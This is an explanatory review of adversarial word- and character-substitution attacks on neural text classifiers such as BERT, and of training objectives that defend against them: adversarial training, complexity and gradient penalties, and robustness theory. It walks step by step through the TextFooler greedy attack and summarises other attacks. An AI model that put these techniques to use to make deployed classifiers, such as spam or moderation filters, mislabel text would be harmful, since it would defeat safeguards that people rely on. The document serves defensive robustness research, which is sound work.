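# Training objectives that limit model complexity as a defence against adversarial changes to text

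## What is a small adversarial change to text, and what does it mean to limit a model's complexity?

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative reviews, or spam and legitimate email. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and a slight rewording is often enough to make one choose the wrong class. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The classifier labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but when "perfect" is replaced with "spotless", it labels the phrase negative with 100% confidence. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example, and the procedure that finds it an attack.

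One family of defences changes the training objective, the quantity that training minimises, to favour simpler models. The hope is that swapping a word for a synonym will change a simpler model's prediction less often. However, "simpler" and "harder to fool" can each mean several things.

### From words to probabilities

A classifier first looks up each word in a table that supplies a vector of numbers, the word's embedding (300 numbers per word is a common size). The layers of the network then combine these vectors into one score per class, z₁ to z_K, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

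pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.88. The model predicts the class with the highest probability. An adversarial example for a text x with true class y is a text x′ that is close to x and that a reader would still assign to y, but for which the model predicts a different class.

A small change is harder to define for text than for images. An attacker who targets an image classifier can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. Text cannot be changed this way. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* that a vector slightly to one side of the embedding for "perfect" usually corresponds to no word, and that readers can see any change to the letters. For text, researchers therefore use a list of permitted edits instead of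 a numerical limit on the size of a change. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, sort attacks by whether they edit characters, words or whole sentences. Attacks on whole sentences can produce text that looks very different from the original, so "small" describes them poorly.

Character edits are the cruder kind of change. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) uses four, which turn "foolish" into "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh" or "fo0lish". Readers still recognise the word easily, but a classifier with a fixed dictionary loses the information in it, because every string outside the dictionary maps to the same "unknown" embedding. Running a spelling checker before the classifier catches many of these edits.

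Spelling checkers don't catch synonym substitutions, but these attacks need a definition of a synonym. Nearest neighbours in an ordinary embedding table are unsuitable because the table places words that occur in similar contexts close together; Li and colleagues found "better" among the neighbours of "worst". Some attackers therefore use embeddings that a further step, counter-fitting, has adjusted so that near neighbours are synonyms. Others take substitutes from WordNet, a hand-built lexical database, or from HowNet, which annotates words with elementary units of meaning known as sememes. Any claim that a model resists synonym substitution applies to a particular list of substitutes, and these lists vary widely in size. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) found an average of 3.4 substitutes per word in IMDB film reviews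 using counter-fitted embeddings filtered by a language model, 3.6 using WordNet and 13.9 using HowNet. For "pie" in "pie dish", WordNet has no substitutes, while HowNet has more than sixty, including "cheese" and "popcorn".

### A greedy attack, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduces TextFooler, an attack that submits texts to a model and uses only the class probabilities it returns. One example in the paper is a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler found the substitutions below, but the probabilities and the order of the swaps are invented for illustration.

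1. Rank the words by importance. The attack deletes one word at a time and records how far the probability of the correct class falls. If the full sentence scores 0.95 for "negative" and the sentence without "contrived" scores 0.70, the importance of "contrived" is 0.25. (Where a deletion flips the prediction, the rise in the other class's probability counts too.) Function words such as "the" drop out of the ranking.
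2. Collect candidates for the top word: up to 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word.
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech, and those that shift the meaning of the whole sentence too far according to a separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder.
4. Submit the sentence with each remaining candidate. If any of them flips the prediction, keep the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stop. If none does, keep the one that lowers the correct class's probability most, and go on to the next word.

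Replacing "contrived" with "engineered" lowers the classifier's probability that the review is negative to 0.80. Replacing "situations" with "circumstances" then lowers it to 0.62, and replacing "totally" with "fully" lowers it to 0.45, so the classifier now labels the review positive.

The search is greedy, meaning it never revisits a word. It also needs few queries, an average of 166 for a review of about 20 words when the target is BERT. On MR, a dataset of short film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. Most of this drop depends on the ranking in step 1. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in random order, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

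Five other attacks come up again and again in this literature, and they differ mainly in where the substitutes come from and how the search proceeds:

- PWWS, from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, is greedy too, but takes synonyms from WordNet, may swap one proper name for another, and orders the swaps by their effect on the probability, weighted by the importance of the original word.
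- The genetic attack of Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, keeps a population of 60 altered texts, mixes pairs of the more successful ones, and mutates the offspring with counter-fitted neighbours that a language model ranks as fitting the context.
- PSO (particle swarm optimisation), which Zang and colleagues adapted to text, draws on HowNet and moves a swarm of candidate texts towards the best versions found so far.
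- BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, keeps the greedy search and lets BERT itself propose words that fit the context; on sentiment tasks a dictionary removes antonyms, which BERT does not tell apart from synonyms.
- TextBugger tries the four character edits and one word swap on each important word, and keeps whichever does the most damage.

Work on new attacks continues: *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) adds another genetic one.

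These edits may preserve meaning less often than the attack papers suggest. Alzantot and colleagues found that 92.3% of readers' labels for altered IMDB reviews matched the original sentiment, and Jin and colleagues report 92% agreement on MR. But when Zang and colleagues put three attacks, including the genetic one, through the same test on short film-review sentences, readers confirmed the original label for only 65.5% to 74.5% of the successful adversarial examples, compared with 90.0% of unaltered sentences. Perhaps short sentences give readers fewer other clues once a key word has changed. Whatever the reason, some of the "errors" that attacks cause are defensible predictions, because the edit changed the text's meaning. A defence that makes a model ignore such changes is credited with preventing an error, even though the original prediction may no longer be right.

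### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that a model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after a given attack has done its work. The share of what, though? Some researchers count every test text, so that a text the model got wrong from the start counts against it. Others count only the texts that were right beforehand. Take two invented models and 1,000 test texts:

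| | Correct before attack | Still correct after | Share of all texts | Share of texts correct before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 800 | 400 | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Model B | 900 | 430 | 43.0% | 47.8% |

Model B does better on one count and Model A on the other, only because the denominators differ. Researchers use both conventions. Jin and colleagues attack 1,000 randomly drawn test texts and keep the misclassified ones in the total. Alzantot and colleagues draw only correctly classified texts, so that differences in clean accuracy don't affect the result, and Zang and colleagues do the same. The attack success rate, another common measure, is usually calculated over only the correctly classified texts. For example, TextFooler reduces BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 90.9% to 13.6%, which is a success rate of (90.9 − 13.6) / 90.9 = 85.0%.

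Accuracy under attack also depends on which attack is used. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, BERT classifiers of Yelp reviews kept 31.0% accuracy under the genetic attack, 6.6% under TextFooler and 5.1% under BERT-Attack. High accuracy can mean that the model is robust or that the attack's search is weak. A review with ten replaceable words and three substitutes for each has 4¹⁰ versions, a little over a million. If an attack tries a few hundred of them and fails, the model may still misclassify some of the others.

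Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which the prediction is correct and a proof shows that no permitted change alters it. Proofs tend to be conservative, so a text without one may still be safe. The true worst-case accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under the strongest attack tried, provided both are measured over all test texts with the same set of permitted changes.

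### Two ways to change what training minimises

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ (the adjustable numbers in the network, embeddings usually included) that make the average error on n labelled training texts small. A regulariser adds a second term:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + λ Ω(θ)

Here ℓ is the error on one text, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class. Ω is a penalty that grows with the kind of complexity the designer wants to discourage, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the error. Suppose a complex model has an average error of 0.10 and a penalty of 5, and a simpler one has an error of 0.14 and a penalty of 1. With λ = 0, the complex model has the lower total. With λ = 0.02, the totals are 0.20 and 0.16, so the objective favours the simpler model even though it fits the training data less well.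 Some regularisers change the error term or the labels instead of adding a penalty, but they also introduce a preference among models that the data alone would not determine.

Adversarial training takes a more direct route. It leaves complexity alone and replaces each training text with the worst version an attacker could make of it:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max over x′ in S(xᵢ) of ℓ(f(x′; θ), yᵢ)

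S(xᵢ) is the set of permitted alterations of xᵢ. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum trains the model to withstand it. For texts of realistic length, S(xᵢ) is too large to search exhaustively, so in practice trainers use a heuristic attack instead, or perturb the embeddings directly without requiring the result to correspond to real words.

How closely training follows the formula seems to matter. Alzantot and colleagues generated 1,000 adversarial reviews once, added them to the training data and retrained the model from scratch. The new model classified nearly all of those reviews correctly but was no more robust on the test set. Morris and colleagues periodically generated new adversarial texts against the model's current weaknesses. Training a small recurrent network this way against TextFooler raised its accuracy under that attack from 2.23% to 29.63%, but lowered its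 clean accuracy from 77.30% to 61.85%. Real results for a different attack, which misspells words, show the same reversal as the invented table. Under that attack, the retrained network is less accurate than the original over all texts (52.60% against 59.01%), but more accurate over the texts each network classified correctly before the attack (about 85% against 76%).

Adversarial training requires the designer to specify S in advance, and it does not ensure protection against edits outside S. A penalty on complexity has the advantage of not needing a list of synonyms, but it may also smooth the model in directions that no attacker would use. The distinction between the two objectives is not sharp. Goyal and colleagues list adversarial training as a form of regularisation in their classification of defences, and for very small changes to the embeddings the two objectives can be nearly equivalent.

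### Four meanings of complexity

Everything now turns on Ω. The oldest reading is capacity, the richness of the set of functions that a model can represent. Parameter count is the crudest measure of it; the overall size of the weights is another. A more careful one, Rademacher complexity, asks how well the set can fit pure noise. Assign each training text a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the function in the set F that agrees best with those labels, and average over many random assignments:

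R(F) = average over σ of [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

If the functions output +1 or −1, a set that can match any labelling scores 1, and a set with a single function scores 0.

Capacity describes what a model could have learned. Sensitivity describes the function it did learn, and how much the output changes when the input changes a little. The standard worst-case measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs:

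L = sup over x ≠ x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)| / d(x, x′)

The distance d can be the distance between embeddings or the number of edited characters, and the Lipschitz constant L means little unless d is specified. If the correct class scores higher than its rival by a margin m, and that margin has Lipschitz constant L, then no change smaller than m/L can flip the prediction.

A model can also count as simple if it retains little information about its input. If X is the input text and Z is the network's internal representation of it, the mutual information I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z) measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X, where H is uncertainty in bits. If a representation retains the fact that a reviewer praised the acting but not which adjective the reviewer chose, swapping one adjective of praise for another cannot change it.

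The last sense of limiting complexity is fitting the labels less closely. The usual error, −ln p, keeps shrinking as p, the probability of the correct class, approaches 1, so training can always lower it further. In a two-class model, a probability of 0.99 requires a margin of 4.6 between the scores, and 0.999 requires 6.9. A regulariser can loosen the fit, for instance by setting the target at 0.9 instead of 1, so that the error is lowest at a margin of 2.2.

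These four come apart even in a toy model. Give every word a fixed sentiment value between −1 and 1, let s be the average over a review, and let the margin in favour of "positive" be w × s, where w is the only adjustable number. Say a review has s = 0.02, and one synonym moves it to −0.01. With w = 100 the probability of "positive" falls from 0.88 to 0.27. By parameter count this model could hardly be simpler, yet its Lipschitz constant with respect to s is 100. (By size of weights it is already complex, so the measures of capacity disagree among themselves.)

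Setting w = 1 lowers the Lipschitz constant to 1 and makes the fit to the labels very loose, with probabilities of 0.505 before the swap and 0.498 after. The same synonym still flips the prediction, because the margin m and the Lipschitz constant L shrink by the same factor, leaving m/L at 0.02. If the model instead keeps only the sign of s, it retains at most one bit about the review, close to the least a useful classifier can retain, but its Lipschitz constant is infinite because the output jumps as s crosses zero. A network with a hundred million parameters can still compute a function whose Lipschitz constant is well below 1.

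## Does theory predict that a simpler model is more robust?

For a linear classifier, a few lines of algebra give the exact damage an attacker can do. Such a classifier multiplies each input coordinate xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products, and predicts "positive" if the total, the score, is above zero. Suppose an attacker may move every coordinate by up to ε. The best attack on a positive prediction moves each coordinate against the sign of its weight, and each move takes ε|wᵢ| off the score:

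largest fall in score = ε (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

The L1 norm of the weights, ‖w‖₁, is the sum of their absolute values. The Euclidean norm, ‖w‖₂, is the square root of the sum of their squares.

A classifier with 100 weights of 0.1 and one with a single weight of 1 and 99 weights of zero both have a Euclidean norm of 1, so a penalty on that norm treats them as equally simple. But their L1 norms are 10 and 1. If an attacker can change each input feature by up to ε = 0.05, they can lower the first classifier's score by 0.5 but the second's by only 0.05.

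That doesn't make the L1 norm the right measure of simplicity for every attack. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, use a general rule: the largest fall is the attacker's budget times a norm of the weights, and the limit on the attacker determines which norm. For the same two classifiers the rule gives:

| Limit on the attacker | Norm that sets the damage | 100 weights of 0.1 | One weight of 1 |
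|---|---|---|---|
| Each coordinate moves by up to 0.05 | Sum of absolute weights | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| The whole input moves a Euclidean distance of up to 0.05 | Euclidean norm | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All movements add up to at most 1 | Largest absolute weight | 0.1 | 1 |

The attacker in the last row looks most like one who swaps words. If the input is a list of word counts, replacing one word lowers one count by 1, raises another by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The classifier that spreads its weight over many words is safer against this attacker. Most of the theory concerns the attacker in the first row, because researchers usually model attacks on images that way.

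### The gap between training and test

Capacity enters through a different question, whether robustness on the training data carries over to new data. Often it doesn't. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite an image classifier that reached about 96% accuracy under attack on its training images and only 47% on test images. Rademacher complexity, the measure of how well a set of functions can fit random labels, limits this kind of gap. If the error on one example lies between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ every function in the set satisfies

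test error ≤ training error + 2B·R + 3B √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples and R is the Rademacher complexity of the errors that the functions make. Yin and colleagues put the worst-case error under attack in place of the ordinary error, which turns R into the adversarial Rademacher complexity. For linear classifiers whose weights have an Lp norm of at most W, and an attacker who may move each of d coordinates by ε, they prove that

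max{ R, c·εW d^(1/q) / √n } ≤ R_adv ≤ R + εW d^(1/q) / √n

Here R and R_adv are the ordinary and adversarial complexities of the scores, c is a constant between 0 and 1, and q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. The adversarial complexity is therefore never smaller than the ordinary one. The extra term grows with √d when the limit is on the Euclidean norm (p = 2), but it does not depend on d when the limit is on the L1 norm (p = 1), because q is then infinite.

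For reviews of 20 words with 300 numbers per word (d = 6,000), and with n = 10,000, W = 1 and ε = 0.05, the extra term is at most 0.039 under the Euclidean limit and 0.0005 under the L1 limit. This comparison favours the L1 norm, because an L1 limit of W = 1 excludes the classifier with 100 weights of 0.1, which the Euclidean limit allows. Including it under the L1 limit requires W = 10. If all the accurate classifiers for a task spread their weight evenly, the W needed for the L1 limit grows with d, so the extra term depends on the dimension again. Yin and colleagues did find that adding an L1 penalty to adversarial training reduced the gap for linear classifiers of handwritten digits, trained on only 1,000 images.

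Whether an L1 penalty is needed also depends on the attacker. According to the general version of the theorem by Awasthi and colleagues, a Euclidean limit on the weights is enough to avoid the dimension factor when the attacker is limited by Euclidean distance. When the attacker is limited by the sum of all movements, any Lp limit on the weights is enough.

Deep networks took longer to analyse because the worst alteration of an input depends on all the layers at once, so the usual layer-by-layer proofs don't work. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the first bound for them. The bound grows with the product of the layers' weight norms, and in the paper's experiments larger norms went with a larger gap. The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. An error rate can't exceed 1, but twelve layers with norms of 2 give a product of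 4,096, and dividing by √n for a million examples still leaves about 4, before including a further factor for the network's width.

For transformers, the architecture behind BERT, the theory covers only a very small case. *Impact of Positional Encoding* (He and Xing, 2026) analyses one layer with one attention head. The model receives a series of worked examples of a noiseless linear relation, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and must predict the next answer. The attacker may shift the whole table of inputs by a total Euclidean distance of ε. A trainable positional encoding (extra parameters that mark where each item stands in the sequence) adds a term proportional to √d/√m to the bound for m training prompts, and under attack a further term proportional to ε/√m. In simulations with d = 5, the gap was indeed wider with the encoding.

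This fits the idea that surplus parameters hurt, but the encoding is surplus by design here because the order of the examples doesn't affect the answer, whereas word order in a sentence matters. He and Xing also compare two upper bounds, and a higher bound doesn't prove a larger gap.

All these theorems bound the gap between training and test error, but the test error can be large even when the gap is small. A classifier that labels every text "positive" has a negligible gap, and no attack can change its output, but it mislabels every negative text. Limiting capacity helps only if the smaller set of classifiers still contains one that is both accurate and robust.

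### When every simple classifier is fragile

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs tasks for which no simple classifier is robust. In one of them, the simple classifiers are the linear ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input coordinate independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.5.

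Suppose, for illustration, that there are 40,000 coordinates and the true label is +1. A linear classifier that adds them all up gets an average score of 800, with a standard deviation of 200, so it errs about three times in 100,000. Random shifts of up to 0.5 per coordinate mostly cancel, changing the score by only about 58. An attacker can instead shift every coordinate by 0.5 in the same direction, which lowers the score by 20,000, to about −19,200.

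Choosing other weights doesn't make the linear classifier both accurate and robust. Its average score is at most 0.02‖w‖₁, but the attacker can reduce the score by 0.5‖w‖₁, and an L1 penalty shrinks both amounts by the same factor. A classifier that uses a single coordinate is immune to the attack, since a shift of 0.5 cannot change the sign of +1 or −1, but it is right only 51% of the time. With three coordinates of equal weight, clean accuracy rises to 51.5% and accuracy under attack falls to 13.3%, because the prediction stays correct under attack only when all three coordinates are right.

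One robust classifier rounds each coordinate to −1 or +1 before adding them. The rounding undoes every shift the attacker can make, so the classifier still errs only three times in 100,000.

Nakkiran acknowledges that rounding is a mild sort of complexity, but a second construction requires much more. Its input is a string of bits plus one extra coordinate that faintly reveals the label. An ordinary classifier reads the extra coordinate and is never wrong. An attacker can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier must compute the label from the bits, which takes time exponential in the length of the string. Both constructions prove that robustness can require complexity, but neither is evidence that it does for film reviews.

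Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, argue that a robust decision boundary may look complicated without coming from a richer set of functions. In a simplified version of their example, one class sits at the points (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and so on, and the other at (1,2), (2,3), (3,4) and so on. A straight line can separate the two classes, but it passes about 0.35 from every point. A chequerboard of unit squares, coloured by whether the two coordinates add up to an even or an odd number, also separates them, and its nearest edge is 0.5 from each point. The chequerboard's jagged boundary is therefore more robust, but it comes from a set of functions with a slightly lower VC dimension (the largest number of points that a set of functions can label in every possible way) than the set of straight lines.

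Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, call a classifier simple when it has few output classes, so their title only seems to contradict Nakkiran's. They trained image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 dataset, merging its ten classes into fewer for some models, and tested every model on the same task of telling one class from the rest. Going from ten classes to six made little difference, but models with four or two classes withstood attacks markedly better.

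Qian and colleagues then built a ten-class classifier out of ten two-class networks. Under one standard attack, its accuracy was 55.4%, compared with 47.4% for a single small network. With a much larger architecture and a different limit on the attacker, accuracy rose only from 43.9% to 44.7%. Ten networks have about ten times the parameters of one, so by parameter count this defence adds complexity. They also found that the ten networks' weak directions aren't aligned, which makes gradient-based attacks harder to carry out. Some of the gain may therefore come from the attack searching less effectively.

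The two papers even report opposite effects of finer training labels, which reduced robustness for Qian and colleagues and increased it for Sanyal and colleagues. One possible reason is that Sanyal and colleagues split natural categories into subclasses, as one might split dogs into breeds, whereas Qian and colleagues lumped unrelated categories together.

### Smoothness takes parameters

The most general result against small models comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. It concerns models with p parameters, fitted to n examples in d dimensions whose labels are partly random. If such a model fits the training data more closely than the noise in the labels would allow an ideal predictor to, its Lipschitz constant L must, up to constants and logarithmic factors, satisfy

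L ≥ √(nd / p)

A model with 10,000 parameters can fit 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, but only with a Lipschitz constant of about 10 or more. Lowering the constant to about 1 takes a million parameters.

The proof starts from a single function f with Lipschitz constant L. It assumes isoperimetry, a property of the data under which the output of every smooth function stays close to its average:

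probability that |f(x) − average| ≥ t is at most 2 exp(−dt² / 2cL²)

where c is a constant that depends on the data. A function that hardly varies cannot output +1 on many inputs and −1 on many others. The chance that f happens to match n random labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A set of N functions has at most N times that chance, which is negligible unless ln N is at least about nd/L². For a model with p parameters of reasonable size, ln N is roughly p, and rearranging gives the law.

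Bubeck and Sellke apply their law to real images, an exercise they call "highly speculative". They guess at the effective dimension of ImageNet, which by their count contains 14 million photographs, and estimate that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The law gives only a necessary condition, so it does not guarantee that training a large model will find the smooth solution.

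The law applies only to models that fit the data below the noise level. This matters for regularisers because, as Bubeck and Sellke note, a training procedure that stops at that level avoids the law. Training a small network to imitate a large one does not avoid it.

Sanyal and colleagues reach a related conclusion about label noise that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Suppose all the data fall into 100 equally common clusters, each containing a single true class, and 1% of the training labels are wrong. By their theorem, about 76,000 examples are enough to put a mislabelled one in every cluster with 95% probability. If a classifier of any architecture then fits all the training labels, every input lies within one cluster's width of a point it misclassifies.

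### Capacity and sensitivity pull apart

Much of the dispute disappears once we distinguish capacity from sensitivity. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that places a smooth bump of the right height on each training point. It takes about nd parameters and can memorise any set of labels, so its capacity is very large, yet its Lipschitz constant stays near 1 when the points lie far enough apart. The one-parameter sentiment model in the previous section had minimal capacity by parameter count but a Lipschitz constant of 100. A limit on capacity removes functions before training begins and may remove the robust ones, whereas a penalty on sensitivity keeps the full set and steers training towards its less sensitive functions.

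Limiting weight norms can restrict both a model's capacity and its sensitivity to input changes. In a network with standard activations, the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch a vector) is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant, so a small product restricts both. A network can therefore have very many parameters and still count as simple in the theorems of Yin and Xiao. The remaining conflict is only that a model with few parameters cannot both fit noisy labels and respond smoothly to its input.

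Low sensitivity of the score does not guarantee robustness either, because rescaling the scores, as in the one-parameter model, changes their sensitivity without changing any prediction. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different prediction. They again find that a model needs about nd parameters to fit noisy data and keep this distance large. In their experiments on two image datasets, the distance grew with network width and tracked test accuracy, while weight norms were not very informative. Xiao and colleagues found norms informative about the gap under attack, but not about ordinary test accuracy.

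Nakkiran's first task shows that it also matters where one measures sensitivity. Replacing the rounding step with a ramp that climbs from −1 to +1 between −0.5 and 0.5 and is flat elsewhere gives a classifier that is just as robust, but at its steepest it is twice as sensitive as plain addition. A penalty on the steepest slope anywhere would therefore favour the fragile linear classifier, whereas a penalty on the slope at the training points would favour the robust one.

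### What fails for text

Nearly all of these results assume that inputs vary continuously and that the size of the attacker's change is bounded in some norm. Word substitution breaks both assumptions. It changes only a few positions, but by a large amount, and this can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the attacker in Nakkiran's first task must flip whole coordinates from +1 to −1 instead of changing all of them slightly. Each flip lowers the score by 2, so overturning an average score of 800 takes about 400 flips. Rounding cannot undo a full flip, so the complex classifier also fails after about 400 flips and loses its advantage.

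Whether text satisfies isoperimetry is also uncertain. Bubeck and Sellke's proof doesn't depend on Euclidean distance, but they see finding realistic data with the property as the main difficulty for other distances, and the same problem applies to a distance that counts edits. Without isoperimetry, the guarantees can become very weak. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) prove bounds for data with no such structure. *Does Order Matter* (2026) summarises one of these bounds as growing only as n^(1/d) for n examples in d dimensions, which is 1.05 for a million texts in 300 dimensions. Transformers add a further complication because self-attention, their central operation, in general has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible vectors. The constant is finite over real texts of limited length, because there are finitely many of them, but it may still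 be very large.

Theorems that assume a finite list of permitted changes match synonym substitution more closely. Yin and colleagues mention earlier work on this finite case and consider it the easier problem, but even a short review can have too many permitted versions to check one by one.

For a linear classifier of word counts, the largest drop an attacker can cause in a positive score can be calculated without a norm. It is the sum, over the replaceable words, of each word's weight minus the lowest weight among the word and its permitted substitutes. If "perfect" has a weight of 1.0 and "spotless" a weight of −0.2, swapping the first for the second lowers the score by 1.2. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't help, because the margin shrinks by that factor too. If both words have the same weight, however large, the swap doesn't change the score, but a penalty on the size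 of the weights brings these two closer only as a side effect.

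## Does penalising a model's gradients make it less sensitive to altered words?

For each training text, a gradient penalty measures how fast a classifier's output changes as the embeddings change, and adds the result to the training objective. This targets the classifier's response to changed words more directly than penalising the size of its weights does.

### What a small gradient guarantees

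Let x be the vector formed by joining the embeddings of a text's words end to end, and let f(x) be the model's outputs. The Jacobian J is the table of first derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j, ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ, is the rate at which output i changes with coordinate j of x. If there is only one output, such as the margin between two classes, the Jacobian has one row, which is the gradient. The Hessian H holds the second derivatives of a single output, ∂²f/∂xⱼ∂xₖ, and describes curvature, which is how the gradient changes as x changes.

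If an attacker shifts the embeddings by δ, the margin becomes

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ + ½ δᵀHδ

For a very small shift, the last term is negligible and the margin changes by at most ‖J‖ × ‖δ‖, the length of the gradient times the distance moved. With a gradient of length 2, a shift of 0.1 reduces the margin by at most about 0.2, so a margin of 0.5 stays positive. Halving the gradient's length halves this maximum reduction, which makes the prediction harder to change provided the margin doesn't shrink too.

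As in Nakkiran's first task, a random shift does far less damage than the worst shift of the same length. In n dimensions, it typically changes the margin only about 1/√n as much, which is about 77 times less for 20 words represented by 300 numbers each. A model can therefore cope well with random noise and still be easy to attack.

### A penalty on the hidden layer

Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2016), in *Learning Robust Representations of Text*, trained convolutional networks with the objective

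minimise L + λ ‖∂L/∂h‖₂

L is the error on a text, and h is a hidden layer of 384 numbers. The network computes h by sliding filters over three to five consecutive words and keeping each filter's strongest response. Li and colleagues left penalties on the input itself for future work because words are discrete.

Training on this objective requires second derivatives, because the penalty is already a derivative of L and gradient descent differentiates it again with respect to the weights. This lengthened training modestly, from about 30 minutes to between 35 and 40.

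Penalising h instead of the embeddings has a side effect. In a two-class version of the network, the last layer computes the margin as w·h + b, and the penalty works out as

‖∂L/∂h‖₂ = (1 − p) ‖w‖₂

where p is the probability of the correct class. Training can lower this by shrinking w, but also by raising p. Suppose a text has a margin of 1 and training multiplies w and b by four. The penalty falls from 0.27 to 0.07 times the original ‖w‖₂, yet every prediction stays the same. The weights that turn words into h enter the penalty only through p, so nothing in it directly limits how far h moves when a word changes.

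To test robustness, Li and colleagues replaced each word of the test texts with a placeholder symbol, with a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%. They compared the penalty with dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training. These are the accuracies with 30% masking, using the best setting of each method:

| Dataset | No masking, no regulariser | 30% masked, no regulariser | 30% masked, dropout | 30% masked, gradient penalty |
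|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 80.5% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Subj (subjective or objective sentences) | 93.1% | 89.8% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| CR (product reviews) | 83.2% | 77.9% | 79.3% | 79.6% |
| SST (film reviews, three classes) | 84.1% | 77.8% | 78.2% | 78.8% |

The penalty beat dropout by 0.1 to 0.6 points. Differences this small are hard to trust because the best of four penalty strengths and the best of three dropout rates were picked after seeing the results. The strongest penalty, λ = 1, did worse than no regulariser on MR (75.5% with 30% masking). Gains were larger when the network was trained on film reviews and tested on product reviews. There, the penalty raised accuracy from 67.5% to 72.0%, though dropout reached 71.6%.

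Masking is random noise rather than an attack, because the masked words aren't chosen for their effect on the prediction. The MR network lost four points when almost a third of the words were masked, whereas BERT lost more than 70 on the same dataset under TextFooler, which targets the words that most affect the prediction.

### Smoothing every layer of a pretrained model

JacHess, which Jukić and Šnajder (2024) introduce in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, starts from the word embeddings and penalises their effect on every layer of the network:

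Ω = Σₖ λₖ ( ‖J⁽ᵏ⁾‖ + Σ over d in D of ‖H_d⁽ᵏ⁾‖ )

J⁽ᵏ⁾ is the Jacobian of layer k's output with respect to the embeddings, H_d⁽ᵏ⁾ is the Hessian of coordinate d of that output, and D is a random selection of coordinates. The norm is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is never smaller than the spectral norm and takes less computation to estimate.

These matrices are too large to compute in full. BERT's embeddings have 768 numbers each, so one Hessian for a 20-word text has about 236 million entries. Jukić and Šnajder use Hutchinson's estimator, which draws a vector v of independent standard normal numbers and computes the squared length of vᵀJ. On average, this equals the squared Frobenius norm of J, and one backward pass computes vᵀJ without forming J. For example, if J has 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, its squared norm is 25. The draw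 v = (0.5, −1.2) gives vᵀJ = (1.5, −4.8), with a squared length of about 25.3. Other draws give values further from 25, but the average is 25. For the Hessians, the method applies the same estimator to the gradients of ten random coordinates per layer.

The weights λₖ are set from the pretrained model, with lighter penalties for layers that have larger Jacobian norms. For example, three layers with norms of 1, 2 and 3 would receive 67%, 24% and 9% of the total weight. The aim is to preserve the pattern of smoothness that pretraining produced. When Jukić and Šnajder instead penalised the most sensitive layers most heavily, BERT's average score fell to 73.3, below the 75.2 it reached with no penalty.

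That score is an average over eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection that includes sentiment, paraphrase and inference. Because the penalty needs no labels, JacHess can be applied either to the training texts or to a separate unlabelled set, in alternation with ordinary training. BERT's average rose to 76.5 with the training texts and 78.3 with the unlabelled set. For LLaMA-2-7b, a seven-billion-parameter language model, the average rose from 86.8 to 87.6 with the training texts and 89.5 with the unlabelled set.

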